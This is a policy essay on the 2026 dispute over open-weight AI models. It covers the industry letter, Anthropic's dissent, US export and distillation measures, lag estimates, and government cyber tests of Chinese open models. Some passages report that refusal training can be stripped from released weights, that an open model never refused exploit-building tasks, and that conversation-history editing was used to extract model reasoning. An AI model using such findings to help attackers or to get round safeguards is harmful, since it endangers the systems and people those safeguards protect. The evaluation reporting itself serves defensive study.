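On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies published an open letter against restricting open weights, and Huang shared it in his first post on X, according to Lichtenberg (2026). In the letter, which appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argued that open models increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models as capable as attackers' models, and that a few closed models would become "single points of failure". They asked the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions.

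The letter did not mention China or Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta, one of those signatories, had opened a paid API for Muse Spark that month, so the claim is true only if Muse Spark doesn't count as a closed frontier model.

By August 3 more than 270 organizations had signed, including Amazon, Mistral and the hosts Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI. OpenAI and Google were not on the first list but joined over the weekend after it came out, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

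Signing was a small change for OpenAI and committed it to nothing. Its president, Greg Brockman, had already said that he had taken no part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese models, and that distillation was a technical problem. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* still named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies warning that open models could be dangerous.

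### Why Anthropic refused to sign

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. Such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret, so a ban on open weights would not help. His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought that open models probably made this risk worse, but that forbidding American businesses to use them would achieve nothing, since legitimate American businesses were unlikely to be the attackers.

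He proposed three other measures: stricter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He admitted that the tests would work only if China took part.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but he did not agree that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. Anthropic prefers to give vetted organizations early access to its cyber models so they can find and fix flaws, without releasing the weights.

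### What Washington had done by December

The White House prepared a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The framework states that it does not restrict open models after they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials were still negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese open-model developer on the Entity List over distillation. The measures in use were narrower, such as bans on government purchases. Anthropic had also made its models harder to copy, for example by stopping users from editing a conversation's history, which people had done to extract the model's reasoning.

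The most important new restriction was the November rule on overseas chip rentals, which affects Z.ai as well as Moonshot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, that month. Safeguards against distillation had helped delay the model, and the chip rule could push it into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which is based on a smaller existing model.

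At the start of December, American policy was slowing the development of new Chinese models but leaving private companies free to use those already published. It was close to what Amodei had asked for on chips and distillation, but did not include the compulsory tests he also wanted.

### The case for restriction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but worried about its effect once AI became far more powerful. If competitors can see and copy the leading developer's work, its lead shrinks, and it can no longer slow down for safety work without risking being overtaken. Bostrom was writing mainly about shared research and code, but published weights have a similar effect.

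In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) focused on misuse and argued that some future models would probably be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Users of ordinary open-source software become safer when they install a fix, but an attacker with a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Seger and colleagues recommended getting some of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving outside researchers controlled access.

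In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's testers at AISI reached a similar view of the risk. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently loses most of its protections against misuse, and people with the weights can often undo the rest, such as the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Safeguards on open models are sometimes weak even before anyone removes them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws.

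The economic argument for restriction is that most of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders rather than the developer. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker using an open model can't make the developer pay for the damage.

### The case for openness

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied to much of this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. To estimate it, a researcher has to identify a specific threat and the existing risk and defences, then show what the open model adds and how easily defenders could adapt. They found that earlier misuse studies had often skipped some of these steps.

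Their method doesn't always support releasing models openly. They found good evidence that open image models had made it easier to produce sexual images of people without their consent, but the evidence at the time that open models increased the risk of hacking was weak.

Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems against an attack by an OpenAI agent, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack could prevent millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, thought this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. AISI also needs model weights for some of its safety research.

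The strongest recent evidence that closed models concentrate power came from the US government. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company running an open model on its own computers would have been unaffected. But if Fable 5 had turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic's ability to switch it off would have protected the public.

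Both sides can accept Kapoor and colleagues' method and still disagree about what to compare an open model with. The better comparison is with what attackers can use freely today, including older open models and closed models they can trick into helping. Someone who compares K3 with Fable instead will conclude that K3 gives attackers nothing new, because Fable is more capable. But Anthropic can monitor and block Fable's users, so an attacker may get more help from a weaker model without those controls.

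### How to measure the open–closed lag

The lag between closed and open models matters for safety because it gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can first find a new kind of software flaw in January and open models can do it in May, companies have four months to fix their systems before anyone can use that ability without monitoring.

A simple formula for the lag is

lag = release date of the open model − date when a closed model first scored at least as high.

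yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this to Artificial Analysis' index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached 3.4 months earlier.

The most widely cited estimate is from Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into a single score. It found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. The lag in months and the gap in points can differ, as its scores for one model show. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. The best closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points.

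Even with a four-month lag, open models may therefore take longer than four months to match today's best closed model. Epoch compares the 8-point gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, Fable 5 was already nine points ahead.

Mozilla reached 4.4 months by another route. It used METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. By Mozilla's fit, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, and the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag follows from how many doublings separate the two:

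log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months = 0.8 × 5.5 months = 4.4 months.

Mozilla also found a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The chip rule and the new safeguards against distillation make that less likely, and a trend fitted to a few models is a poor basis for a forecast.

Epoch estimated the lag at three months in October 2025, so the gap widened slightly before K3. By September 1, after K3's release, Mozilla put the gap at 5 points on Epoch's index. The lag seems to vary within a range of a few months as developers take turns releasing models.

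### What government tests found

The average lag can hide a longer or shorter one for dangerous skills. Hacking has the best evidence.

| Evaluator and skill | Open model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all abilities | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

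AISI's 70 short tasks ranged from ones that a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that usually need a security expert. The result for long attacks is weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag appears to have shrunk. Open models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

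In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking by Epoch's ranking, was 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in that area. Z.ai's own CyberGym result placed GLM-5.3 above those models, so it seems to overstate GLM-5.3's relative hacking ability. CAISI found something similar for GLM-5.2 in programming. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The model trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a well-known public programming test, but by 19 on a private test that CAISI had created. The private result is more trustworthy because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not.

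K3 was furthest behind the leading closed models at the most dangerous part of hacking. UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on a test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases. The institutes had switched off those models' external safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

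An open model can help attackers even if it is less capable than the best closed ones. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. Defenders with the same model could still have been exposed, because the flaw was already known and the delay was in delivering the update.

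The evidence on biology is much weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not measure whether the answers were right. A confident wrong answer would count as a failure of safeguards even if it ruined an attacker's experiment. OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss tested biological ability more directly, but the open models it covered are now more than a year old.

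These results support neither a ban on all open models nor the view that openness is always safer. K3 increased what an unmonitored attacker could do, but less than publishing the best closed models would have. The governments have good estimates of that increase, but nobody has yet measured how much K3 helped defenders.

### Who gains from restrictions, and who gains from openness

OpenAI and Anthropic would gain if the U.S. government removed their cheapest competitors from the market. Their investors would gain too, since the two companies received over 60 percent of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026.

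David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate open-source competition. An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a ban to the administration every three to five months. The source's account and Amodei's denial could both be true, because the denial covers Anthropic and the source did not name the companies or allies involved.

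Anthropic can benefit without a ban, because chip controls and action against distillation slow Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models compete with Claude. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it sells more chips when open models spread and fewer when Washington restricts exports. Microsoft and Amazon also gain from open models because they host them. The Next Web reported that Kai-Fu Lee called the companies that had not signed the letter "far more interesting" than those that had. Lee has an interest in the dispute too, because he founded a Chinese developer of open models that competes with Anthropic.

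Most participants therefore recommended the policy that would make them the most money. OpenAI and Google are partial exceptions because they signed a letter defending their competitors, though they gave up little by signing and would have lost goodwill by refusing. A company's motives are a good reason to check its evidence, but they don't show whether an open model helps attackers. The government tests are just as informative whatever the companies' motives.

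### How liability would change a developer's decision

A law that made developers pay for harm caused by their models would give them a reason to consider that harm before release. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million more by publishing a model than by keeping it closed, but publishing it has a 1 percent chance of leading to an attack that would not otherwise have happened and that costs outsiders $30 billion. The expected harm is $300 million.

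| Legal position | Developer's expected cost | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | Yes |
| Full liability | $300 million | No |
| Full liability, but the developer has only $2 billion to pay with | $20 million | Yes |
| Full liability, and the model adds only a 0.1 percent chance of the attack | $30 million | Yes |

In the third case, the developer can't lose more than it owns, so it ignores most of the harm. A government could address this by requiring insurance, if insurers would sell it. In the last case, other models would already have made the attack almost as likely, which is Kapoor and colleagues' point in financial terms.

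Victims would also struggle to prove which model an attacker had used on a private computer. The executive order that officials discussed in 2025 would have avoided this problem by making American hosts responsible for breaches, but misuse of private copies is harder to address. A host that earns at most a few dollars per million tokens would probably drop a Chinese model rather than accept liability for it.

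### Compulsory tests and delayed release

A duty to test a model before release costs

cost of the test + profit lost through delay + chance of failing × profit expected from publishing.

Suppose the test costs $1 million and the developer loses nothing through delay, because it sells the model as a closed one in the meantime. If the model has a 10 percent chance of failing and the developer expects to gain $100 million by publishing it, the total expected cost is $11 million, of which $10 million comes from the chance of failure.

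Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests allowing models onto the American market only after they pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also from Just Security, considers restrictions on Chinese models in particular and points to K3's lack of guardrails. Requiring tests for market access gives the government influence over developers that want American revenue, such as Moonshot, which could lose its contract with Amazon. But a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in the United States could release it without passing the tests.

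A compulsory delay between selling a model and publishing its weights could even increase the developer's profit. In the earlier break-even example, the developer kept $1 per million tokens while it was the only seller and 20 cents after other hosts joined. Every 100 trillion tokens sold before publication rather than after would bring in another $80 million. Hosts and their customers would bear most of the cost of the delay. Developers short of chips, as Z.ai and Moonshot have been, would gain much less, and so would Nvidia, which profits when others run its models.

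A six-month delay on top of a four-month lag would give defenders ten months to prepare. This would improve safety only if they had access to the best closed models and repaired their systems in that time. Developers in countries without such a rule could also publish comparable models sooner.

### The EU exemption and models that earn money

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts developers from these duties for models they release under a free and open-source licence, if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

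A company can lose the exemption by making money from the model, as Qiu and colleagues point out. Under the Act's preamble, this includes charging for technical support and other services, as well as for the weights. The European Commission took a narrower view in its 2025 guidelines, which count payments users can't avoid but generally not optional services sold alongside a model that anyone can use freely.

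| Business model | Likely treatment of the model |
|---|---|
| Free weights under an MIT licence, with an optional paid API (DeepSeek) | Can qualify |
| Free weights under Apache 2.0, with optional paid installation (Mistral Large 3) | Can qualify |
| Free for small companies, paid for larger ones (Stability) | Doesn't qualify |
| Free for most users, but large hosts need an agreement (Kimi K3) | Doesn't qualify |

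The exemption also doesn't cover any model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models have to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they charge for them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which is 58% of the threshold.

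The exemption saves the developer of a smaller model some paperwork, which costs little compared with training. A developer that could collect large royalties from hosts, as Moonshot hopes to, would not give them up to qualify for the exemption.
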